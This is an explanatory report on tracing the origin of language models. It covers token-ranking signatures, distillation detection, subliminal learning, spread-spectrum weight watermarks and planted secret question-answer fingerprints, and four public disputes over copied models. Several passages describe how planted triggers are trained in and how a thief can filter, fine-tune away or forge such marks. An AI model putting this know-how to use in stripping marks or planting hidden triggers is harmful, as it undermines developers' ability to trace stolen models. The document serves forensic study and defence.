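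The test needs far more information than most companies give their customers. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major provider that still revealed token probabilities, and only for a few models. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. A model can't produce most of the conceivable orders. In the paper's small example, a model with seven tokens and three internal numbers could produce only 352 of the 5,040 orders. With a realistic vocabulary, the share is close to zero, so an order that one model can produce is almost certainly impossible for another.

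This still takes a long list of tokens. The researchers needed the order of the top 2,481 to distinguish an 8-billion-weight OLMo model from its chat version.

A thief can erase either signature with very light fine-tuning. After one additional training step, which moved no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small Pythia model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings that the researchers had recorded. However, both signatures depend only on the last part of the model, so a thief who fine-tuned only the earlier layers would leave them intact.

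Signatures are most useful for checking whether a leaked file is genuine. Suppose someone offers to sell what they claim are the weights of a closed model. If the model's official API provides long rankings, an outsider could collect a few and check whether the file's last layer could have produced them. If it couldn't, the file isn't the model behind that API. If it could, the seller almost certainly has the real last layer, and probably the rest.

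### Has the model learned from another's answers?

Distillation is harder to detect than copying because the distilled model keeps the weights and much of the behavior of the model it started from. Wu and colleagues tried to find traces of distillation using DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. They collected 24 answers from V3 to each of their 250 prompts through DeepSeek's API, then checked how often the first token from each of 13 smaller models matched V3's usual first token.

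Two of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 agreed with it 85% of the time, but so did a model from another Chinese laboratory, and two ordinary Qwen models agreed with it 86% of the time. As a group, the distilled models did not differ significantly from the others in how often they agreed with R1 (p = 0.13). The researchers suspect that Chinese developers use similar training data.

More encouragingly, the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers agreed with DeepSeek-V3 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the Llama model it started from. Comparing a model with the one it started from removes most of the similarity that isn't due to copying. But this is only one pair, and training on another good model's answers might have had the same effect. An examiner also has to know the starting model, which a company that publishes nothing can conceal.

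*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the examiner has the suspect model's weights and can query the supposed teacher through its API. This matches the dispute over Kimi K3 and Claude, where only Kimi K3's weights are public. The method generates its own test inputs, so it doesn't need the original training data, and then computes a statistical score for whether one model learned from the other. The paper reports that it improved detection accuracy over the best earlier methods by 59.6% and 71.2% on two standard image datasets, and by 20.0% for models that generate images from text.

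These results don't carry over directly to language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so the examiner can compare two complete sets of probabilities for any picture and adjust the picture smoothly to bring out differences. A chatbot's input is made of separate tokens, its answers are open-ended, and its API usually returns only text. A language model may also have learned from several teachers and a lot of web text. The gain was much smaller for picture generators, whose output is also open-ended. An examiner also can't tell from an improvement over earlier methods how often the method would accuse an innocent company.

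### Hidden traits as a test of ancestry

Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, which might offer another route. In their experiment, summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), they instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers that had nothing to do with owls. When they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, it also began to prefer owls. They found that the effect occurs mainly when both models share a starting point.

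That condition suggests a test for shared ancestry. A developer could give a copy of its own model an unusual preference, have the copy write number sequences, and fine-tune the suspect model on those sequences. If the suspect model picks up the preference and unrelated models don't, it probably shares a starting point with the developer's model.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. The follow-up research is mostly about locating, explaining or blocking the hidden signal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, but the researchers already knew how the models were related.

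A working test would face several obstacles. The examiner would need to fine-tune the suspect model, which requires either its weights or a paid fine-tuning service. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one follow-up study found that the trait disappears if the hidden instructions differ between training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour can also make the student more likely to choose similar colours, so the examiner would have to look at the whole pattern of changes. Most importantly, nobody has measured how often unrelated models would pass. The test would also be of little use for detecting ordinary distillation, where the new model normally starts from different weights.

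### Innocent reasons for similar answers

Shared public training data is the best-documented innocent cause of resemblance between models. Wu and colleagues compared models that different organisations had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Models from the chip company Cerebras use a different vocabulary and training recipe from Pythia, yet their corrected similarity to it was 0.35, against 0.15 for pairs with no known connection. RWKV, which has a fundamentally different architecture, reached 0.43. Two Pythia models of different sizes already resembled each other within the first 1% of training, when they still answered the factual prompts correctly only very rarely, so correct answers alone do not explain the resemblance.

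A model can also pick up another model's phrasing from AI-written text that its developer collected from the web. The date a phrase first appeared can help show whether this is a plausible explanation. A phrase that chatbots have used for three years could have come from many sources, but if it first appeared in a model released last month, a rival's new model is less likely to have picked it up from the web.

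Two companies may also have started from the same open-weight model or trained on the same public set of AI-written examples. One could then easily mistake traits in the other's model that came from this shared source for traits copied from its own.

The best protection against a false match is a suitable comparison group. An examiner who wants to know whether a Chinese model learned from Claude should compare it with the company's previous model and with other Chinese models of the same date, preferably ones with the same starting point. If most of them resemble Claude just as closely, the resemblance is no evidence of copying. If the suspect model resembles Claude clearly more than the others do, someone probably used Claude's answers or weights. The examiner can't tell from similar answers alone which were used, or whether the company got the answers directly from Claude or from a dataset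 someone else had published.

| Test | What the examiner needs | What a match can show | Errors and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a name | A few questions | The name was in the training text or the instructions | About 26% to 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once; easy to change |
| Overlap of likely tokens | 250 prompts; the five or more likeliest tokens for each | Which models are probably related | Ranks a same-family pair above another pair 87% to 90% of the time; shared data looks like shared weights |
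| Training order, by querying | The developer's ordered training data; a reference model; often millions of requests | The suspect model depends on that training run | Valid p-values; missed 3 of 41 fine-tuned models |
| Training order, from text alone | Several hundred tokens and retrained copies of the original, or far more text | The text depends on that training run | Approximate p-values with retraining; heavy fine-tuning hides the trace |
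| Output signature | The original's last layer; token probabilities or very long rankings | The suspect model has exactly the same last layer | Picked the right model in small tests; any change to the last layer erases it |
| Distillation detection | The suspect's weights; access to the teacher's API | The suspect model learned from that teacher | Results for image models only |
| Transfer of hidden traits | The ability to fine-tune the suspect model | The models share a starting point | No published test; error rate unknown |

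## Marks planted in a model before it is stolen

A natural fingerprint, such as the arrangement of a model's hidden units, is the same in every copy. If a developer runs its model on 5,000 servers and a thief takes the weights from one of them, comparing weights can identify the model but not the server. To tell the copies apart, the developer can plant a mark, called a watermark, that differs in each one. The mark in a stolen copy would then identify one server and one date, so investigators would know which logs to search.

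If Meta had put a different mark in each download of LLaMA, it could have traced the files leaked in 2023 to one recipient's copy, although someone might have stolen that copy from the recipient.

### A label in the weights

Brown and colleagues, who showed that compressing weights makes them faster to steal, also designed a "forensic watermark" for tracing the copies. It holds a 128-bit message, enough for an exact time and the name of a data centre or server. They use an error-correcting code to add check bits, so that the developer can recover the message even if a few bits come out wrong. They then spread all the bits over randomly chosen weights in a single layer.

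The technique they adapted is called spread-spectrum watermarking. In its basic form, each bit has its own secret set of weights and a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. For a 1, the developer nudges every weight in the set slightly in the direction of its sign, and for a 0 in the opposite direction. To read the bit later, the developer multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results:

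$$\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i (w_i + \gamma b s_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i w_i + \gamma b R$$

Here $w_i$ are the original weights, $s_i$ the signs, $R$ the number of weights that carry the bit and $\gamma$ the size of each nudge; $b$ is 1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Because the signs are random, the original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a remainder of about $\sigma\sqrt{R}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The nudges don't cancel out. Brown and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $6\sigma/\sqrt{R}$, so the nudges add up to $6\sigma\sqrt{R}$, six times the usual remainder. With 10,000 weights per bit, each nudge would be 6% of $\sigma$, yet the developer would misread only about one bit in a billion in a freshly planted mark.

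Fine-tuning could weaken the mark if it pushed the weights in the opposite direction. To make this less likely, the researchers run one batch of ordinary text through the model, calculate the direction in which training would move the layer, and remove any part of the mark that lies along that direction. The calculation takes 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip once the weights and text are in memory. At that speed, one chip could mark 10,000 copies in 17 minutes. The layers of a frontier model are much larger, but a developer could probably still compute a new mark every time a server loads the model.

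The researchers fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million tokens at a wide range of step sizes and still recovered the full message without errors.

They report only that the raw error rate stayed "below 3%", but the code they name can correct only about 1.4%, or seven wrong bits out of 511, using 64 check bits. At a full 3%, about 15 bits would be wrong, and decoding would fail about 98% of the time. Most likely, the true rate was well below 3%. Or they may have shortened the code by leaving out the 319 of its 447 message positions that a 128-bit message doesn't use. Seven errors would then be 3.6% of the remaining 192 bits, but decoding would still fail roughly one time in five at an error rate of 3%.

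The discrepancy doesn't cast much doubt on the idea, because a developer can easily use a stronger code. A standard code of the same length that carries 130 message bits corrects 55 errors, or nearly 11% of its bits.

The small amount of fine-tuning in the watermark test is a bigger limitation. When Brown and colleagues repaired a heavily compressed model, they trained it on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in that test. The mark might survive that much training, since changes unrelated to the secret signs tend to cancel out, but the test doesn't show it. The researchers also state that they did not test deliberate removal. For example, a thief with copies from two servers could compare them to see where they differ.

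The developer needs the suspect's weights to read the mark. If the thief has reordered the hidden units, the developer must first restore the order by matching them to the original model's units. A readable message is extremely strong evidence. Even if a developer had marked a billion copies, a random 128-bit message would match one of their marks about once in $3 \times 10^{29}$ tries.

### Secret questions with planted answers

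If a suspect company sells access to its model but doesn't release the weights, the developer can't check them for a mark. But the developer can train its own model in advance to give unusual answers to secret questions, and later ask the suspect's chatbot those questions. Researchers usually call these question-and-answer pairs fingerprints too, even though the developer plants them.

Pairs that are both inconspicuous and harmless to the model are hard to find. A model can learn to respond to a string of random tokens without getting worse at anything else, but a thief can easily detect such a string and block it. Natural questions avoid this problem, but training a model to give random answers to hundreds of them noticeably damages its general ability.

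Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use natural questions with sensible but uncommon answers. In their example, the marked model replies "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. To choose an answer, they rank the possible next tokens, skip the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The original model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 1.4%.

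They then fine-tune the model on the pairs, mixed with some ordinary text that the model itself generated. After each training step, they move the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. This let them add 24,576 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes could add, with little loss on a standard set of tests. The pairs also survived ordinary fine-tuning better than those from the earlier schemes.

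The large number makes false accusations less likely. Suppose the developer asks $M$ secret questions and accuses the suspect if at least $m$ answers match. Because it picked each answer at random from $k$ candidates, an unrelated model has at most a $1/k$ chance of matching any one of them. The probability of a false accusation is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

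If the thief's fine-tuning erases 40% of the marks, six of 10 questions will still match. With $k = 3$, this gives a limit of 24%, which is too high to be useful as evidence. With 100 questions, 60 matches give a limit below one in a million. The formula is conservative, since most unrelated models would match far less than a third of the time.

A developer also uses up questions each time it proves a case, because other thieves can then block any question it has revealed. If each accusation used 100 questions, a set of 24,576 would be enough for 245 accusations, while a set of 100 would be enough for only one.

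The developer can also give each customer or partner a copy with different questions. Several recipients could then run their copies side by side and reject any answer on which they disagree, but the questions that all their copies share would still work. If each copy contained a random half of the 24,576 pairs, any 10 copies would share about 24. An eleventh copy would contain all 24 only about once in 17 million cases, so the shared questions could identify the group. With 1,000 pairs in total, the 10 copies would share about one, which is too few to identify anyone.

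### How the marks wear off

Fine-tuning has completely erased some planted answers. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier schemes, IF-SFT and Chain&Hash, on three models. They fine-tuned each marked model separately on each of three common datasets. Their own scheme, KinGuard, trains the model on more than 300 short texts about six invented members of two families. To check a suspect model, the developer gives it the first half of a text and measures how well it continues the text.

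| Marked model | IF-SFT after fine-tuning | Chain&Hash after fine-tuning | KinGuard after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 62% to 98% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 73% to 81% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.5% to 87.5% | 0% to 10% | 92% to 100% |

KinGuard's scores look much better than they are because guessing alone scores 50%. They measure how well the test separates the planted texts from ordinary ones, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. The other two columns give the share of secret questions that still worked, which should be about zero for an unrelated model. A KinGuard score of 62% is therefore barely distinguishable from no mark, while 98% is very good.

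Merging a marked model with another model can also dilute the mark. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) marked a model by training it to stop giving its usual answers to 100 questions it had answered confidently. They then merged it with an unmarked relative. With one common merging method, 99% of the questions still showed the mark when the marked model contributed 40% of the blend, but only 11% did when it contributed 20%. With another method, all the questions still showed the mark even when the marked model contributed only 10%.

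Fine-tuning damaged the mark more, because the model gradually recovered the missing answers. After 20,000 training steps, only 18% to 23% of the questions still showed the mark. A missing answer also has more innocent explanations than a strange one. The suspect model might never have learned the answer, or its service might have refused the question, which can look like the mark because a refusal shares few words with the expected reply. To rule out these explanations, an examiner would have to ask comparable models the same questions.

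These results mostly concern changes that a thief might make for reasons other than hiding the theft. A thief who is trying to hide it can do more. For example, a thief who runs the stolen model as a service can inspect each question before the model receives it and edit each answer before the customer sees it.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against a host who knows the method but not the secret questions. They say their attacks bypass all ten completely while keeping the model useful to customers, but in their detailed results, 6% of the secret questions still worked for one scheme and 35% for another. None worked for the other eight. These include Nasery's own scheme with 24,576 pairs, so adding more pairs is no defence if a filter stops all of them.

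The attacks exploited weaknesses that many schemes share. Some developers look for an exact string of words, so small changes to the answer can prevent a match. A developer can accept looser matches, but an unrelated model is then more likely to match by accident. Models also tend to be unusually confident about answers they have memorised, and unnatural questions stand out from customers' questions.

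Such filtering works only while the thief controls the service. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and ask the secret questions directly. To avoid detection, the thief would have to remove the marks from the weights without knowing how many there are or having any sure way to check that they are all gone.

For now, a matching set of secret answers is good evidence that a suspect has the marked model, but a failure to match is very weak evidence of innocence.

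### Marks that pass through distillation

A distiller is unlikely to ask any of the developer's secret questions, so the new model probably won't learn the planted answers. A mark can survive distillation only if it is present in the ordinary answers that the distiller collects.

One way to mark a model is to give it a slight preference for certain words. The provider uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model a little more likely to choose from one half. Readers would not notice the preference, but another model trained on enough of the marked model's answers should pick up some of it.

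Suppose unmarked text uses the favoured half 50% of the time and the distilled model uses it 51% of the time. Over $n$ tokens, the excess measured in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{0.01\,n}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = 0.02\sqrt{n}$$

To reach five standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests, the provider needs 62,500 tokens of the suspect's text. If the distiller dilutes the answers with other data and the preference falls to a tenth of its former strength, the test takes 100 times as much text, or about 6 million tokens. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which is only approximately true of real text. The provider can check the result by scoring the same text with 999 random keys, much as the permutation test compares a model with its own shuffled copies.

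Such a mark is hard to keep secret. The scheme that kept 35% of its test questions in Nasery and colleagues' attacks leaves a similar statistical pattern in a model's answers on certain topics. The pattern also leaks into other answers, and the attackers could partly learn it by studying those answers. A distiller with millions of answers might be able to do the same.

Another approach is to rehearse the theft. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, start with an image classifier that they have trained to give planted labels to certain trigger images. They train a second model to imitate its answers to ordinary images, then show this imitation the trigger images and measure how often it gives the planted labels. If it does badly, they adjust the original so that the next imitation will do better. Writing $\theta_T$ for the original's weights, $\theta_S$ for the imitation's and $L$ for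 the imitation's error on the trigger images, the adjustment uses

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_S} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_S}{\partial \theta_T}$$

The last term describes how a small change in the original model alters a copy trained on its answers. With an ordinary mark, the units that respond to the trigger images may contribute almost nothing to classifying other images, so someone who trains a copy using only the original's answers about other images copies none of the mark. The rehearsal makes the units used for trigger images overlap with those used for other images. After a single pass through the training data, the planted labels appeared far more often in models that the researchers actually extracted from the original.

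The experiments covered only image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The rehearsal also used an imitation with the same design and training data as the original, whereas a company distilling Claude would use its own design and data. No one has tried the method on a chatbot, so it is not known whether it would work on one.

A provider that follows the September advice from NSA, CISA and FBI will already be altering the answers it gives suspected distillers, and could mark them at the same time. It could use a different key for each network of suspicious accounts. If one of those keys later matched a finished model, the provider would have evidence that the model was trained on answers from that network, which it could not get from its logs alone. The model's developer might still have bought the answers from whoever ran the accounts, rather than running them itself.

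If the provider suspects the wrong customer, a mark would also do less harm than a worse answer, because the customer would get slightly different wording but equally good reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any altered answers. SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are being quietly downgraded.

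### Claiming somebody else's model

The calculations above assume that the developer chose its marks before it saw the suspect model. If a dishonest accuser instead asked a rival's chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions, kept the 100 strangest answers, and presented them as marks it had planted, the rival's model would match all 100.

An accuser could just as easily invent a mark in the weights by taking 10,000 of the rival's published weights and setting each "secret" sign to match the sign of the weight. The weights would then add up instead of cancelling out, and their total would be about 80 times the usual remainder. A genuine mark of the kind Brown and colleagues designed gives only six times the usual remainder. In their paper on the 24,576 pairs, Nasery and colleagues cite work by Russinovich and Salem (2024) on developers who falsely claim another company's model.

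The best reply is to register the marks in advance. The developer writes down its secret questions and answers, adds a long random number, and computes the hash of the whole list:

$$c = H(\text{questions and answers}, r)$$

The developer publishes the hash $c$ or deposits it with a neutral party, which records the date. The hash reveals nothing useful about the list, and the random number $r$ prevents anyone from checking guesses about its contents. In a dispute, the developer reveals the list and $r$, and anyone can recompute $c$. Changing a single answer afterwards would give a different hash. For a mark in the weights, the developer would register the secret positions and signs instead.

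To avoid wasting all 24,576 questions on one case, the developer can hash each question-answer pair separately and reveal only 100 that an examiner chooses at random. The random choice also stops the developer from picking only the questions that happen to work.

A dishonest accuser could still register many lists and later reveal whichever best matches the accused model. If each list has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an innocent model, someone who registers a million lists can expect one match. An examiner therefore has to know how many lists the accuser registered and require a stronger match as that number grows. The same applies when a developer scans thousands of models.

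Registration establishes the date of a mark but doesn't prove who made the model. A thief could plant their own registered mark in a stolen copy, which would then contain both marks. The developer can respond by producing the original, which contains only the developer's mark. To produce a version with only their own mark, the thief would have to remove the developer's.

Once secret questions and their answers are public, anyone could also frame an innocent company by training the answers into its open-weight model and uploading the result under the company's name. Examiners should therefore test only files or services that demonstrably come from the accused, and only with questions that nobody has revealed.

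### Copies taken before the mark goes in

A mark can only help trace copies stolen after the developer adds it. If a developer marks its model only when each server loads it, the stored original and any backups and half-trained versions remain unmarked. The forensic watermark is easy enough to add to every file the developer saves. Planted answers are less practical for unfinished models because they require separate training, and the rest of the model's training might erase them.

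If a thief already has an unmarked copy, the developer can still identify the model by its natural fingerprints but can't tell which machine it came from. If the developer marks all its running copies, finding no mark would be a small clue. The thief may have taken the file from storage, stolen it before the marking began, or removed the mark.

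## Four disputes over where a released model came from

Four public disputes between early 2024 and January 2026 are useful tests of the evidence for a model's origin. Anyone could download the suspect models and their supposed sources, so examiners could compare the weights directly. One model leaked through a customer, and the other three accusations were about reusing freely available weights without credit. None of the cases involves proven espionage by a state.

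### Miqu and Llama 2

In late January 2024, someone using the name miqudev uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face without explaining where it came from. Many users thought it was a leaked Mistral model, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed this. He described the file as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further. He didn't say what the watermark was or whether it had helped Mistral trace the leak.

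Mensch's post gave researchers a case with a known answer. Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, using the fast version of their permutation test, and got a p-value below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$. Quantisation hadn't hidden Miqu's origin. They also compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, and got unremarkable p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, which shows that the shared design didn't cause the match with Miqu.

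The comparison points to Meta's model as the ancestor but does not identify Mistral as the company that modified it. To identify Mistral, an outsider would have needed Mistral's private copy, the key to its watermark, or Mensch's admission.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In late May 2024, two Stanford students and a third author released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said training it cost less than $500. Within days, a GitHub user accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The two projects' code was nearly identical apart from some changed names.

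Matching code is weak evidence of matching weights, because the authors could have trained their own model with MiniCPM's public code. Comparing the weights would also have required care. MiniCPM's developers had built their model on Meta's Llama 3, so large parts of it would match any other model built on Llama 3.

The best evidence was a rare ability. MiniCPM could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of Chinese texts from around 300 BC. Its developers had scanned and labelled the training images themselves and had not published them, yet Llama3-V could read the characters too. (Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe the characters as oracle bone inscriptions, which are several centuries older.)

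MiniCPM's developers then tested several image models built on Llama 3 on 1,000 of these characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading 87% of the time, while no other pair of models ever agreed. Llama3-V misread 236 characters and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 characters on both lists. If the mistakes had been independent, only about

$$1{,}000 \times 0.236 \times 0.194 \approx 46$$

characters would have been on both. Some characters are hard for any model, so a larger overlap isn't surprising by itself. But the figures also imply that the two models gave the same wrong reading for roughly 118 characters. Two models that had learned the script separately would be very unlikely to do that.

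Distillation is a poor explanation, because the authors would have had to ask MiniCPM about images they didn't have. The unpublished scans worked much like the secret questions some developers plant in their models, although nobody had intended them to.

Critics also said that Llama3-V's weights looked like MiniCPM's with random noise added. Adding noise does little to hide a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein added it to a small Llama model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Noise as large as the weights reduced the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 54% to 26%, about the same as guessing, but their measure of the match with the original was still at 99% of its maximum.

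The two Stanford students apologised to MiniCPM's developers and withdrew the model. The headline of a Global Times report that Nasery and colleagues cite calls this an apology for plagiarism. The students said the third author had written the code, and admitted only that they had failed to check it against earlier work.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion weights and is a mixture of experts, so it contains many small alternative networks and uses only a few of them for each token. On 4 July, a GitHub account called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that the unnamed poster claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The accompanying paper lists six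 authors but no university or employer.

The paper alleges "upcycling", in which a developer copies an ordinary model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training. Alibaba had openly made one of its own models this way. To look for signs of it, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's four attention matrices. For matrix $M$ in layer $l$, they calculated the standard deviation of all its weights,

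$$\sigma_l^M = \text{std}(M_l)$$

Both models have 48 layers, so this gives four lists of 48 numbers for each. The correlations between Pangu's lists and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models, including these two, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also checked models with known ancestors, such as Alibaba's upcycled one, and found very similar lists within each family.

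These checks make the accusation worth taking seriously, but a correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it looks. The p-value would be about $10^{-21}$ if the 48 layers were independent measurements, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so each list is closer to a smooth curve. Any two curves that rise gradually towards the last layer will correlate strongly, even if the models are unrelated.

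If the curves contain only as much information as six independent points, the p-value would be about 0.004, and a search through 11 other models would find a match this good by chance about 4% of the time. Six is only an illustration, but nobody can calculate a meaningful p-value without knowing how strongly the layers depend on one another.

Later tests of the method gave mixed results. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with those for different-sized models from one series, even around 0.92. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not equal a correlation of 0.92. Zhang and Goldstein, however, ran a benchmark in which the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly.

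The two results are compatible. The benchmark tests whether a method can recognise derived models, and Chen and colleagues also found that models with a shared base score high. But some unrelated models score high too, so one high score isn't enough to establish that two models are related. Chen and colleagues' own measure separates related from unrelated pairs better, but for attention matrices it uses nearly the same quantity, so much of the improvement may come from the other matrices they include.

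After the original repository disappeared from GitHub, HonestAGI's supporters offered further evidence. In a re-upload of *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, sweetsky123 compared the small constants that both models add to the results of their attention matrices. The pattern of these constants across the layers was again very similar in the two models. Qwen models up to version 2.5 have the constants, while most other open-weight models don't, but having them is only a design choice, which Huawei could have copied. The similar pattern is better evidence, but it has the same problem with smooth curves. The re-upload also concedes that some other pairs of models overlap in two of the four attention matrices.

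Zhang reports that critics found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's open-source code, but anyone may use that code to run a model they trained themselves.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had correctly licensed and marked the open-source parts (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The lab's response explains the copyright notice but not the similar weights.

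The next day, an anonymous author who claimed to work at the lab published a long account in Chinese (HW-whistleblower, 2025). The author alleges that another team took an outdated in-house model and returned a modified Qwen as Pangu 135B V2. The author also insists that their own team trained two other large Pangu models from scratch. The account is detailed and not uniformly hostile to Huawei, which makes it somewhat more believable. But outsiders can't confirm who wrote it, and the story about 135B V2, even if true, wouldn't establish where Pangu Pro MoE's weights came from. sweetsky123 mentions similar messages from other supposed insiders and calls them unverifiable.

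The supposed insiders also said that Huawei's developers had changed the model's vocabulary, which sweetsky123 suspects was meant to hide the copying. Zhang and Goldstein's method can get around such a change by using the tokens that both vocabularies share. It finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, then measures how closely that rotation agrees with a simple one-to-one matching of positions. If each embedding contains $n$ numbers, the agreement $c$ is $n$ for a perfect match, and the p-value is approximately

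$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for having searched every possible matching. With $n = 896$, the result is meaningful only if $c$ exceeds about 102.

To test this, they took a small Qwen model with embeddings of that length, erased them all, and trained the model with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, $c$ was only 94.5 and the test found no match. After 3.3 billion, the p-value was $10^{-4750}$. The other layers had apparently forced the new embeddings back into the old arrangement. The method also found no match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were trained independently but have very similar designs, so a similar design alone isn't enough to produce a match.

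A test of this kind suits the Pangu dispute much better than a correlation between 48-point curves. The dispute still has no agreed outcome, and a February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper lists Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". DIGITIMES reported that the departure of the Huawei lab's director in March revived interest in the case, but the departure isn't evidence of where the weights came from.

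### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The South Korean government is paying for a national AI project in which companies must train their own models from random weights. KoreaTechDesk reports that reusing any trained weights disqualifies a model. One of the five competing teams, the startup Upstage, released Solar Open 100B around the end of 2025. Almost immediately, Ko Suk-hyun, head of rival Sionic AI, claimed on social media that the model might be a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

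The suspicion had some basis, since Upstage had built an earlier model, SOLAR 10.7B, by stacking the first 24 and last 24 layers of a Mistral model, as it said at the time. But Ko's evidence this time was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which are the factors by which a model multiplies its internal numbers before each main step. These weights normally start at 1 and often stay positive and fairly close together.

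Cosine similarity is misleading for numbers like these. Take the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1.0 \times 1.1 + 1.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1.0}{1.0^2 + 1.1^2 + 0.9^2} = \frac{2.99}{3.02} \approx 0.99$$

because both arrows point in nearly the same direction as (1, 1, 1). (The denominator is this simple because both lists contain the same three numbers.) Correlation first subtracts each list's average, leaving (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0), and then calculates the cosine:

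$$r = \frac{0 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.1) + (-0.1) \times 0}{0^2 + 0.1^2 + (-0.1)^2} = \frac{-0.01}{0.02} = -0.5$$

So the lists are 99% similar by one measure and negatively related by the other. More generally, if the standard deviation of each list is a fraction $k$ of its average, then

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{1 + rk^2}{1 + k^2}$$

For two unrelated lists, $r$ is 0. If the values in each list vary by about 18% around their average, the formula gives roughly 0.97, very close to the figure that Ko presented as evidence of copying.

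Sionic AI later published its own correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It adds comparisons that the original claim lacked, with INTELLECT-3, which another company had fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi, a separately developed Microsoft model.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned from the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |
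| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Solar was more similar to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model Upstage had supposedly copied. Solar's layers were also almost as similar to GLM layers with different numbers (average cosine similarity 0.940) as to those with the same number (0.950), whereas a straightforward copy should match its original layer by layer.

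Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3's perfect score was trivial, as it would have been if the fine-tuning had left the scaling factors unchanged. The fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of the factors in the early layers, but by such small amounts that the correlation still rounded to 1.00.

The low correlation between Solar and GLM removes the basis for the accusation but doesn't prove Upstage innocent. The 47 layers that Sionic AI compared contain about 190,000 LayerNorm weights, less than 0.0002% of a 100-billion-weight model. A thief could also change them and adjust neighbouring weights to compensate. Sionic AI accepts that these weights alone can't settle where a model came from, and recommends methods that use much more of the model.

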